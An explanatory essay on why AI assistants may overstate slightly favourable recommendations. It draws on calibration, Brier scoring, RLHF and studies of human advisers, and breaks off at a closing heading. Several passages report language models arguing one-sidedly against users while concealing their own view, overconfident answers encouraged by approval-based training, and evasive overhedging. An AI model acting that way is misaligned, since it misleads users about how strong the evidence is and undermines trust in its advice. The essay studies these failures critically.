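# Training AI assistants to recommend slightly favourable actions without overstating the case

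## What is a small-edge recommendation, and when is it overstated?

A small-edge recommendation is advice to take an action that is probably better than its best alternative, but only slightly. Much ordinary advice is like this, such as advice on choosing between two similar drugs or two job offers. An adviser overstates a small-edge recommendation by presenting it as more certain, more beneficial or better supported than the evidence warrants. Human advisers have always had reasons to do this, and AI assistants (chatbots built on large language models) may learn to do so too, because their developers train them partly on human approval and people may prefer answers that sound more certain.

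A small edge is a modest expected advantage of one action over its best alternative, given what the adviser knows. Suppose a manufacturer has to choose between two packaging suppliers for the coming year, for an order worth about $1 million. Its adviser has one quarter's price quotes and references from two other customers. Supplier A quotes lower prices than supplier B but delivers late more often. Counting all costs, including those of late deliveries, the adviser estimates a 55% chance that A will be cheaper over the year. If A is cheaper, the firm saves $100,000 compared with B; otherwise, it pays $100,000 more. The expected saving from choosing A is therefore 0.55 × $100,000 − 0.45 × $100,000 = $10,000, or 1% of the order.

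### Four things that advice conveys

The adviser has to convey how likely A is to be the better choice, how large the benefit is, how good the evidence is, and how firmly the firm should act. These are separate matters, so the adviser can be honest about one and still overstate another.

Probability is the obvious place to overstate. If the adviser calls A "clearly cheaper", or says 80% where the evidence supports 55%, the implied expected saving rises from $10,000 to $60,000. The size of the benefit can grow without any false statement at all. "A could save you $100,000" is true, and it is ten times the expected saving. Probability and size also have to be kept apart because the likelier winner is not always the better choice. If a bad year with A cost the firm $130,000 instead of $100,000, A would still have a 55% chance of being cheaper, but the firm would do better on average with B.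 (The break-even loss is about $122,000.)

The quality of the evidence is separate from the probability. One more reference could easily change a 55% estimate based on one quarter's quotes, but is less likely to change one based on ten years of invoices. An adviser who describes two phone calls as "a full review of the market" has overstated the evidence even if the 55% is right. A recommendation can also be too firm. In the supplier case, a one-year contract, with supplier B kept in reserve, suits a slight preference. A three-year exclusive deal treats that preference as settled, much as an investor can lose money on a real advantage by staking too much on it.

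Medicine has an established way to separate some of these. Guideline panels use a system called GRADE to rate evidence and grade their advice. *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013), which a newer GRADE Book is gradually replacing, treats the separation of evidence quality from strength of recommendation as the system's defining feature, so readers can't infer one from the other. For example, high-quality trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for inoperable lung cancer lengthens life by a few months on average but brings more harm and burden, so a panel may reasonably make only a weak (or conditional) recommendation. Conversely, only low-quality evidence supports giving plasma or vitamin K to a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull, but the danger to life can justify a strong recommendation.

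*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a benchmark of how language models' advice changes when the same odds appear as gains or as losses, has each model give a recommendation (yes, no or uncertain), a risk rating and a confidence rating in separate fields. The ratings run from 1 to 5, and the prompt does not explain in detail what a confidence rating of 4 means, so they cannot be checked against outcomes the way a stated probability of 55% can.

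### Leaving out the case for B

The adviser can overstate all four matters at once by leaving out B's better delivery record, even if every remaining sentence is true. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, counts it as lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. It also lists selective emphasis as a way of steering a user.

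Leaving out objections can mislead the adviser as well as the client. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked 200 volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions. The volunteers chose an answer, wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each, and then gave the probability that they were right. Those who wrote only a reason against their choice gave more realistic probabilities than they had under ordinary instructions. Writing only a reason in favour had no effect, which the researchers took as a sign that people think of supporting reasons anyway. Writing one of each brought no significant improvement. The objections in that group often just qualified the supporting reason, which suggests that a token "of course, the other option has its merits" will not help much, and that the case for the other option has to be one that could change the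 choice.

Current models do give one-sided advice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) forced six models to pick a side on 220 contested questions, then asked them for help on behalf of a user who leaned one way. When the user leaned against the model's side, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% never disclosed that the model had its own view. The experiment shows that the models argued selectively, but it cannot show that they overstated the evidence, because the questions have no correct answer. Inability does not explain the selective argument, since all six models could argue either side at nearly full strength when asked outright.

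### An overstated, an evasive and an honest answer

An overstated version of the supplier advice might read:

> Go with A. Our review of the market shows it is the stronger supplier, with savings of up to $100,000 a year. I would lock in a three-year contract now, while the price is good.

An evasive version:

> Both suppliers have strengths and weaknesses. The right choice depends on your priorities, and you may want to consult a procurement specialist before deciding.

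And an honest one:

> I recommend A, but it is close. I think there is about a 55% chance that A will be cheaper, with an average saving of roughly $10,000, though over the year it could turn out $100,000 cheaper or $100,000 more expensive. I have only one quarter's quotes and two references. B is late less often, so I'd choose B if a late delivery would stop your production line. Otherwise, I'd sign with A for one year and keep B's number.

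The evasive answer contains nothing false either. Its fault is that the adviser withholds a view the firm asked for. Such over-hedging misreports a small edge just as overstating does, but in the opposite direction, making 55% look like 50% or like no information at all. Pradhan and colleagues found many examples of it. On public policy, two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B, reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. Yet when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of those questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Reticence about student debt or taxation is at least defensible in a machine that advises millions of people, but it is much harder to defend when a firm asks which cardboard supplier to use.

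Guidance for AI assistants tends to discourage evasion, but it is hard to apply to close calls. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from a research organisation, proposes that an assistant with enough context should give a recommendation when the user asks for one. OpenAI's October 2025 text ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That ranking suits questions such as the population of Paraguay. With the suppliers, the meaning of "right" is unclear, because A can be the right recommendation on the evidence and still turn out to cost more. Even if "right" means that A turns out cheaper, the ranking alone does not settle how confidently to recommend A when the chance of that is 55%. Hedging is better only if the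 difference between a hedged and a confident wrong answer is more than about 1.2 times the difference between a hedged and a confident right one, and the text does not give the size of either difference.

The same version told the assistant to avoid percentages unless asked, and to use phrases such as "I think" when it has a leading guess that could well be wrong. But "I think A" could mean 55% or 75% confidence. "A, but only just" also follows the rule and makes clear that the edge is small. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a later update to the document, in August, that removed some outdated guidance and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

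### Why a small edge is still worth recommending

An assistant can recommend option A and also say how small its advantage is. A firm that has to buy packaging from one of two suppliers still needs to choose between them, even if one is only slightly better.

Declining to choose also costs money. If the evasive answer leads the firm to toss a coin, the firm gives up $5,000 on average, half of A's expected advantage. If every week without a contract costs $5,000 in emergency purchases, two weeks of deliberation use up the whole $10,000. Small advantages also add up. A firm that took the 55% option in a hundred independent choices like this one could expect to gain $1 million and would finish ahead about four times in five.

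However, closeness can be a reason to wait if waiting would bring useful information. A trial order that showed for certain which supplier would be cheaper would be worth up to $45,000 to the firm, because it would remove a 45% chance of losing $100,000. If each week of delay costs $5,000, the firm could justify waiting up to nine weeks for that result. It could not justify waiting for two more references if it would choose A whatever they contained. The adviser should therefore recommend A now unless an affordable inquiry could change the choice.

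Guideline panels follow a similar rule. Schünemann and colleagues say a panel may recommend that a treatment be used only in research if the evidence is insufficient, further study could greatly reduce the uncertainty, and the study would be worth its cost. In other cases, they urge panels to overcome their discomfort and make a recommendation even when benefits and harms are closely balanced. They quote the US Preventive Services Task Force's statement that "decision makers do not have the luxury of waiting for certain evidence," but accept that such a recommendation will be weak.

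### Checking a stated probability

Nobody can tell from one order whether 55% was the right figure. Checking it takes many pieces of advice and starts with calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements prove right. If the adviser says "55%" two hundred times, the favoured option should win about 110 times. People tend to fall short of this. Koriat and colleagues report typical earlier results in which answers that people rated 70% likely were right about 60% of the time, and answers rated 90% likely about 75%. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports earlier findings that language models' stated confidence is also weakly calibrated, and that their explanations can leave a reader more confident than the model's own internal estimate warrants.

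A useful adviser needs resolution as well as good calibration. Resolution, which some authors call discrimination, is the degree to which an adviser's stated confidence separates cases with different success rates. Suppose the favoured option wins 60% of the time in half of the firm's purchasing decisions and 50% of the time in the other half. An adviser who says "55%" every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and never tells the firm which decisions are the better bets.

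The Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 proposal by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes account of both. Let q be the stated probability that A will prove cheaper, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The score is (q − y)², and lower is better. An adviser whose true belief is 55% can work out what each possible report would score on average:

| Stated probability q | Score if A is cheaper | Score if B is cheaper | Expected score at a true 55% |
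|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.55 | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.2475 |
| 0.60 | 0.1600 | 0.3600 | 0.2500 |
| 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.6400 | 0.3100 |
| 1.00 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.4500 |

The expected score is 0.55(1 − q)² + 0.45q², which rearranges to 0.2475 + (q − 0.55)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero when q is 0.55 and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when the adviser reports the true probability. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) notes that, for any true probability p, reporting q adds (q − p)² to the expected score. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the adviser reports its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts Brier's remark that forecasters could not "game" his score.

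Plausible alternatives fail this test. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and y, without the square, the expected penalty at a true 55% would be 0.55 − 0.1q, and the adviser would do best by claiming certainty (q = 1). A reward based only on whether the answer is correct, which is common in training models to reason, does not depend on q. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that it gives the same reward for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and so encourages overconfident guessing.

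*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives the average Brier score over many cases as uncertainty, minus resolution, plus miscalibration. Uncertainty is how unpredictable the outcomes are to someone who knows only the overall success rate. In the purchasing example it is 0.2475, which is also the score of an adviser who always says "55%". If an adviser correctly says "60%" for some cases and "50%" for the others, resolution lowers the score by 0.0025 to 0.2450. If an adviser says "80%" every time, miscalibration adds 0.0625 and the score is 0.3100, worse than the 0.25 of an adviser who always says "50%".

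The table also shows that reporting an honest 55% instead of 50% improves the expected score by only 0.0025, so the honest report of a small edge scores best, but only slightly. The Brier score also measures only the stated probability, so an adviser could state a perfect 55% and still quote the $100,000 or push the three-year contract.

### How assistants learn from approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of turning a language model into an assistant. People read two or more answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score new answers by how much people would prefer them. They then adjust the assistant over many rounds so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. A person comparing the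 three versions of the supplier advice would do so on the day the assistant wrote them, a year before anyone could know which supplier was cheaper. Without that outcome, y, the Brier score can't be calculated, so the person has to judge the advice by how it reads and by whatever they can check.

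## Does having to justify advice make human advisers overconfident?

Having to justify advice does not generally make human advisers overconfident. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify one's judgement to others accountability. In two experiments that measured confidence directly, accountable people were less overconfident than others in one and simply less confident in the other. Accountability can probably raise confidence as well, mainly in advisers who have already made up their minds and expect the client to blame them for a bad choice. The evidence for this is less direct, because it comes from what such people think about and choose to read rather than from the probabilities they state.

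### Conforming, self-criticism and bolstering

The psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed that people respond to accountability in three ways, depending on whether they know the audience's view and whether they have already taken a position. People who know the audience's view and have not committed themselves tend to move towards it, which saves effort and avoids an argument. People who don't know it try to anticipate objections, which leads them to consider several sides (pre-emptive self-criticism). People who have already committed themselves would look weak if they changed their minds, so they search for reasons why they were right (defensive bolstering).

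If the packaging firm's adviser knows that the purchasing director likes supplier A, the easy course is to recommend A. If the adviser doesn't know what the director thinks, they have a reason to work out the case against A before someone else does. An adviser who recommended A last week may spend this week collecting good references for A.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested the theory on 325 people. The participants stated their positions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment, and spent five minutes per issue writing down their thoughts, either beforehand or afterwards. Some believed that their answers were anonymous. The others expected to defend their positions to a liberal participant, a conservative one, or one whose views they didn't know. Two coders scored the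 thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant that the writer saw only one side, 3 that they recognised two, and 5 that they also considered how the two were related.

| Audience | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
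| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Having to face an audience whose views they didn't know made people think in more complex ways if they had not yet taken a position, and in less complex ways if they had. People who believed they were anonymous had about the same complexity scores whether or not they had taken a position. The effects were modest, and even the most self-critical group had an average complexity score well below 3.

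People also shifted their stated views towards their audience's, but only if they wrote down their thoughts before stating those views. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, they averaged 5.49 for a liberal audience, 4.37 for a conservative one and 4.80 with no audience. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift whichever task came first. They concluded that people had thought their way towards the listener's view, rather than only saying what the listener wanted to hear. An adviser who does this may sincerely believe the resulting advice.

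None of this measures confidence. Someone can write down only the case for A and still say "55%".

### What happens to stated confidence

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed people real test-takers' answers to 16 items of a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the test-takers' responses. People who expected to justify their views predicted more accurately, and their confidence was more realistic. More complex thinking helped to explain both improvements. Simply caring more about the answer does not seem to have the same effect. Tetlock and colleagues cite evidence that making a judgement more important can worsen overconfidence.

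Accountability can also lower confidence for bad reasons. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) asked 160 undergraduates to predict a student's grade average and, in a second scenario, the likelihood that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser. In the grades task, some participants learned only that the student studied 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned facts that earlier raters had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that the student played tennis a few times a month. The experimenters told everyone to predict the university's average, about 3.0, if they had no useful information.

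The useless facts pulled predictions towards the average of 3.0. The typical distance from it fell from 0.58 to 0.32 grade points among people who expected no questions, and from 0.62 to 0.11 among those who expected an interview about their judgements. An adviser who shrank a 55% estimate towards 50% in the same proportion as the interview group would give about 51%, losing most of the small edge.

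Accountable participants made predictions no more moderate than others did when they had only the study hours, and more extreme ones when they had further relevant evidence pointing the same way, which suggests they were not simply playing safe. From their written thoughts, they seem to have read too much into weak evidence. One took the student's failure to date anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, and so of bad grades. Accountable participants were also slightly less confident overall (4.39 against 4.71 on the rating scale for grades, with a similar gap for the patient). Tetlock and Boettger call the result a form of underconfidence, and attribute it partly to complex thinking, which had reduced overconfidence in the personality task.

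When a decision is close, an adviser who imagines every question the board might ask risks treating each one as a reason for doubt.

### What advisers read before they face the client

*Giving Advice or Making Decisions in Someone Else's Place* (Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2005) provides the best evidence for the opposite danger. It studies confirmatory search, which means looking mainly for information that supports a choice one already favours.

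In the first experiment, 61 students in Munich chose between a bottle of champagne and a lottery ticket. Thirty chose for themselves. The others interviewed a fellow student for a few minutes about gambling and then picked the gift they thought this "client" would prefer. Some of these advisers only made a recommendation, while others made a choice the client had to accept. All of them expected to meet the client again, and they could win both gifts by matching the client's preference. After a provisional choice, participants saw the titles of 16 short arguments, half of them supporting that choice, and decided which to read in full.

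People choosing for themselves read an average of 3.00 more supporting than opposing arguments. Advisers who only made a recommendation were more balanced, with a difference of 1.57, and advisers who made a binding choice were the most one-sided, with a difference of 4.19. No participant changed their provisional choice after reading.

Binding advisers might have wanted to reassure themselves, or they might have been preparing to face the client. The second experiment distinguished between these explanations. Sixty students all acted as advisers, choosing between a lottery ticket and a bottle of wine, and this time the reading material consisted of facts about the gifts. Half expected to meet the client afterwards and explain their choice, while the rest expected to leave separately and never see the client again.

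| Adviser's role | Must justify? | Supporting items read | Opposing items read | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | No | 3.20 | 1.67 | +1.53 |
| Recommends | Yes | 2.20 | 1.27 | +0.93 |
| Makes a binding choice | No | 1.60 | 2.80 | −1.20 |
| Makes a binding choice | Yes | 3.60 | 1.47 | +2.13 |

Advisers whose recommendations were binding and who would never meet the client were the most self-critical group in the experiment. Those who had to explain themselves to the client read more than twice as many supporting items and about half as many opposing ones. Jonas and colleagues concluded that these advisers were collecting material to defend themselves, because the prospect of a meeting should have made little difference if they had only wanted to reassure themselves.

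Advisers who only recommended showed no such rise. Their difference fell slightly, but with 15 people in each group, that could easily be chance. They read less of everything when they had to justify themselves, which does not support the idea that accountability always makes people more thorough.

A follow-up survey only partly fits this explanation. The researchers asked 78 other students to imagine themselves in one of the four situations. Those who imagined making and justifying a binding choice cared most about making a good impression, and those who imagined making one without justifying it cared least. But all four groups reported about the same desire for information that would confirm their decision. Either people do not notice this motive in themselves, or imagining the situation does not reproduce it.

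The experiments measured how advisers searched for information but not their stated confidence. Advisers who read one-sidedly might still have given a sensible probability if asked how likely the client was to prefer the wine. The samples were also small, although the second experiment reproduced the first one's gap between binding and non-binding advisers who expected to meet the client.

It is unclear which group most real advisers resemble. Jonas and colleagues place the two roles at opposite ends of a continuum, because a patient who knows no medicine may accept whatever the doctor recommends. A consultant whose report the packaging firm can ignore is close to one end, and a purchasing agent who signs the contract is at the other.

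### Does giving reasons raise confidence by itself?

Preparing a justification requires an adviser to think of reasons, but general-knowledge experiments by Koriat and colleagues suggest that this alone does not raise confidence. Writing one supporting reason, with nobody to defend it to, made no difference to their volunteers' confidence. By the same logic, a manager who asks "Why A?" and gets the adviser's best argument for A has probably done little harm, but has not made the adviser's confidence more realistic either.

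A longer justification may have a different effect. In another experiment by the same researchers, volunteers wrote down every reason they could find for and against both possible answers and rated the strength of each reason. Their confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason for the rejected answer (0.00).

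Together with the gift experiments, this suggests how having to justify advice could inflate confidence. Advisers who expect blame read more supporting material, and people with stronger supporting reasons feel more confident. There is some evidence for each step, but these experiments did not test both in the same people. The correlation between stronger reasons and confidence might also arise because people who already feel sure rate their reasons as stronger.

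Advisers can also misread the evidence they find. Jonas and colleagues cite work by Russo, Medvec and Meloy showing that once one option is ahead, even people with no initial preference interpret new information in its favour. Their confidence tends to grow with the distortion, and they are poor at noticing it in themselves. The risk is especially high when the options are close, because an early lead for one can bias how the adviser reads the next price quote, which then seems to confirm the lead. Having to justify the final decision appears to reduce the distortion only in people who are already prone to a lot of it.

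### Asking for the case against

Asking people for opposing reasons is the most promising remedy for overconfidence in these experiments. Writing out all the reasons on both sides improved calibration even more than writing a single opposing reason. When people listed both sides in full, the remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers they rated 90% or 100% likely.

The remedy is easy to get wrong. Writing one reason on each side was not enough, even when another 44 volunteers wrote both reasons before choosing an answer. People also found opposing reasons hard to produce. Koriat and colleagues had to exclude 11 of the 66 people asked to write only opposing reasons, because they had written mostly or entirely supporting ones. The benefit did not seem to come from extra effort, since writing a supporting reason also took effort and did not help.

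A manager who wants a realistic estimate should ask the adviser for the best case for B, and check that the answer is a case for B. "A's late deliveries are a concern, but its prices make up for them" is still an argument for A. A better answer would be "One late delivery in the busy season could cost more than A saves all year", which the firm can look into.

### Justifying advice that pays the adviser

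Some advisers need to justify their advice to themselves as much as to the client. In the experiments in *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020), advisers recommended one of two investments and earned a commission that depended on which one they recommended. Those who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments gave biased advice more often than those who learned about it later. The researchers explain this as self-deception: an adviser who has not yet formed a view can come to see the better-paid investment as the better one, and still feel honest. That should be easiest when the options are close, because a small change in how the adviser weighs the evidence can reverse the recommendation.

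Advisers may also search for evidence fairly but report it selectively. Jonas and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people playing travel agents looked at the evidence in a more balanced way than people deciding for themselves, but passed on more information that supported their recommendation than conflicted with it. People advising as friends passed on both sides evenly. A client can therefore receive an overstated case from an agent who knows the evidence is more mixed. *Advising or Convincing?* raised the same concern about language models, which argued one-sidedly although they could argue either side.

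Professionals also adjust what they emphasise to suit the people they answer to. *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting and found that accountability could lead them to stress what was acceptable to the groups they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information. If those groups like confident advice, an adviser has a reason to give it even when the evidence doesn't support it.

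### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

Organisations can hold advisers accountable for how they reached a recommendation (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Outcome accountability seems risky when an action is only slightly favourable, because a sound recommendation with a 55% chance of success still fails 45% of the time. An adviser who expects blame for each failure has reason to prepare a defence in advance, or to avoid recommending anything.

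Laboratory research mostly favours process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews studies in which it made people less likely to keep investing in failing projects and encouraged more thorough analysis. In one, by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, it also produced better-calibrated probabilities.

But the reviewers doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people who had to explain their process did not know what the evaluators considered a good one, which encourages self-criticism. Employees usually do know, and can follow the approved procedure whether or not it works. The comparison may also have been unfair because people accountable for process typically expected an interview, which may have signalled respect for their views, while some of those accountable for outcomes were offered only a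 bonus.

A much longer experiment found the opposite. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned 1,850 people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month geopolitical forecasting tournament, with questions such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. One group was held accountable only for accuracy, another for process, and a third for both equally. Half of the process score came from activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts, and the other half from how useful other trained forecasters found their written explanations.

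The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and calculated Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The group accountable for accuracy scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. Grading explanations seems to have made the forecasts worse but the explanations better, since the process group's explanations did more to help other people forecast accurately.

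The different audiences may explain much of the conflict with the laboratory results. The tournament's process group had written guidelines and received examples of highly rated explanations, so its members knew what their judges liked. The accuracy group received scores about three times a month and could learn from them over many questions, which a single laboratory session does not allow. But the process group's worse Brier score could also come from poor resolution or underconfidence, so it does not show that the group was overconfident.

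Chang and colleagues also compared people accountable for accuracy, who scored 0.282, with people who had no accountability, who scored 0.411. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the groups were not well matched, as the researchers acknowledge, and the people without accountability received no feedback on their forecasts, which might account for much of the difference.

### When justification inflates confidence, and when it corrects it

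*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the conditions under which accountability weakens a bias, leaves it unchanged or amplifies it. For overconfidence, the most important condition is probably when advisers learn that they will have to justify their advice. Those who know from the start, and do not know what the client wants to hear, have good reason to look for weaknesses in their own view. This is also the case with direct evidence from stated confidence. The main risk here is that advisers become too self-critical and dismiss a small but real advantage.

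Having to justify advice is most likely to make advisers overconfident when they have already chosen what to recommend, will be blamed for a bad result, and must defend the choice in person. A commission makes this worse if they know about it before weighing the options. If they know which option the client prefers, having to justify their advice is more likely to make them agree with the client than to make them overconfident, and the client may mistake that agreement for independent support.

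The wording of the request may also matter. Patil and colleagues suggest that "justify your views" and "help us to understand why you see things as you do" can put people in very different frames of mind, though researchers don't yet fully understand the effects. Jonas and colleagues propose asking advisers which sources they consulted and why they left others out, rather than asking them to defend the option they chose. They cite an experiment in which having to justify one's choice of information reduced confirmatory search, but they had not tested the idea on advisers.

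The packaging firm could apply most of this with little effort. Its managers could keep their preference to themselves and tell the adviser at the start that they will want the best case for each supplier and a probability. They could then score those probabilities over many purchases, rather than blaming the adviser for one late delivery from supplier A.

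## Do people reward advisers who overstate?

People tend to reward advisers who overstate when they can't easily check whether the advice was right. When they can check, a confident mistake damages an adviser's credibility more than a hesitant one. Advice about slightly favourable actions is especially hard to check, because a sound recommendation fails almost as often as it succeeds. Listeners seem to object mainly to advisers who sound unsure of themselves, not to all uncertainty, and an adviser can recommend an option firmly while giving an honest probability.

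### Why confidence persuades

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other agreed with the first about whether each stock would rise but claimed about 15 percentage points more confidence, so both were right about the same stocks. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right more often. Price and Stone attributed this to what they called the confidence heuristic, the habit of taking a confident adviser to be a competent one.

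The students may also have compared the advisers one stock at a time. Suppose two advisers recommend supplier A for a hundred similar purchases, and A proves cheaper in 55 of them. One adviser always puts the chance that A will be cheaper at 55%, and the other always says 80%. A client who judges after each purchase which adviser was closer will pick the one who said 80% in the 55 cases where A was cheaper, even though that adviser's average Brier score is worse.

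Other psychologists proposed the calibration hypothesis, which is that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they learn how accurate the person is. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested it with courtroom testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In one experiment, described in the British Psychological Society's magazine *The Psychologist*, participants heard from two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) concluded from a later pair of experiments that credibility depends on whether people had good reason for the confidence they expressed. This kind of judgement seems to take some maturity, since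 in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly calibrated informants but five- and six-year-olds did not.

Both theories predict that a confident adviser will be more persuasive when nobody knows the adviser's record, but their predictions differ about what happens once people learn it.

### What happens when people can check

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied advisers' confidence and accuracy separately. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants assigned probabilities to ten-pound ranges and earned lottery tickets for accuracy, measured by a version of the Brier score. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-length photograph, then named one range, and participants could revise their estimates. Confident advisers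 claimed 95% certainty on average and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, accurate advisers named the right range every time, while inaccurate ones missed by two to four ranges. Participants learned the true weight after each of these five photographs.

People rated confident advisers as more credible than unconfident ones when the advisers were accurate (4.00 against 3.67), but less credible when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). Confidence made no clear difference to advisers' influence, which the researchers measured by how far people moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's. People moved 84% of the way for accurate advisers and 54% for inaccurate ones.

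The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser was. Some got this feedback free, some got none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket. Participants could win at most two tickets on each photograph.

| Feedback on accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
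| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Costs one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Without feedback, inaccurate advisers had as much influence as accurate ones. People rated confident advisers as less credible when they had no feedback (3.54) than when they could see that the adviser was accurate (4.41), but they followed the advice about as closely in both cases. Asking clients how much they trust an adviser may therefore underestimate how much the adviser's confidence sways them.

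Confidence also discouraged people from checking. People with a confident adviser bought feedback an average of 0.63 times out of five, compared with 1.58 times for those with an unconfident adviser. Among people who never bought feedback, confident advisers had about twice the influence of unconfident ones (0.83 against 0.42). Among those who bought some, confidence made no difference to influence. People chose whether to buy feedback, so buyers and non-buyers may have differed in other ways too.

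The inaccurate advisers in these studies were easy to catch because they were wrong five times in a row, some while claiming 95% certainty. An adviser who says 80% when the truth is 55% is much harder to catch. Over five purchases, the option this adviser recommends has about a one in four chance of winning at least four times, a record that fits the 80% claim well. A firm that signs one packaging contract a year would need five years to collect this much evidence. Sah and colleagues suggest that the overconfident adviser in the stock experiments may not have exaggerated enough for the students to notice. The people who compare an AI assistant's answers during training often get no feedback on outcomes.

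### Competition and good news

Overstating can also help advisers sell their advice. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) found that advisers selling to customers in experiments were overconfident even without competitors, and that overconfidence helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident, even when some advisers were better than others. An honest adviser in such a market can lose business for saying "55%". If clients respond by discounting everything advisers claim, they will take an honest 55% to mean that the adviser has no idea.

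Clients may also want good news, which tempts advisers to exaggerate the size of the benefit as well as its probability. Stavrova and Evans (2019), in *Examining the trade-off between confidence and optimism in future forecasts*, asked 144 Americans to imagine owning a small clothing business and hiring two analysts. One analyst was 80% certain of their sales forecast and the other 76%. When the more certain analyst also predicted the larger rise in sales (5% rather than 1%), participants leaned towards that analyst, averaging 6.61 on a scale where 5 was neutral and 9 was a firm preference. When the more certain analyst predicted the smaller rise, the average was 5.31, not reliably different from neutral.

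In their other experiments, people playing the analyst knowingly chose methods that gave more optimistic but less reliable forecasts. They also overestimated how strongly clients would prefer optimism to confidence. Some advisers may therefore exaggerate to please clients who would have accepted a less optimistic forecast. The businesses were imaginary, though, and the two analysts differed by only four percentage points in certainty, so real clients might choose differently between a reliable forecast and an optimistic one.

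### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Listeners seem to react differently to "There is a 55% chance that A will be cheaper" and "I'm not sure, maybe A", even though both convey a similar degree of uncertainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) had people make forecasts with the help of advisers who expressed uncertainty in different ways. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. People may therefore accept that the future is uncertain but still want an adviser who is sure of the analysis. If so, the packaging adviser can say "I recommend A, which has a 55% chance of being cheaper" without losing much credibility.

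Some listeners distrust high confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, to identify people who stop to question their first response. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed highly predictable. The researchers found this pattern in financial advice, product performance and sports outcomes.

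They also found that advisers appeared more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, even if it was lower on average. This is encouraging for an honest adviser, who would say "55%" about the packaging suppliers and perhaps "90%" about a clearer decision. But an adviser who couldn't tell stronger cases from weaker ones could make the same impression by varying the numbers at random, at least until someone compared them with the outcomes.

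### Confident and hedged answers from AI

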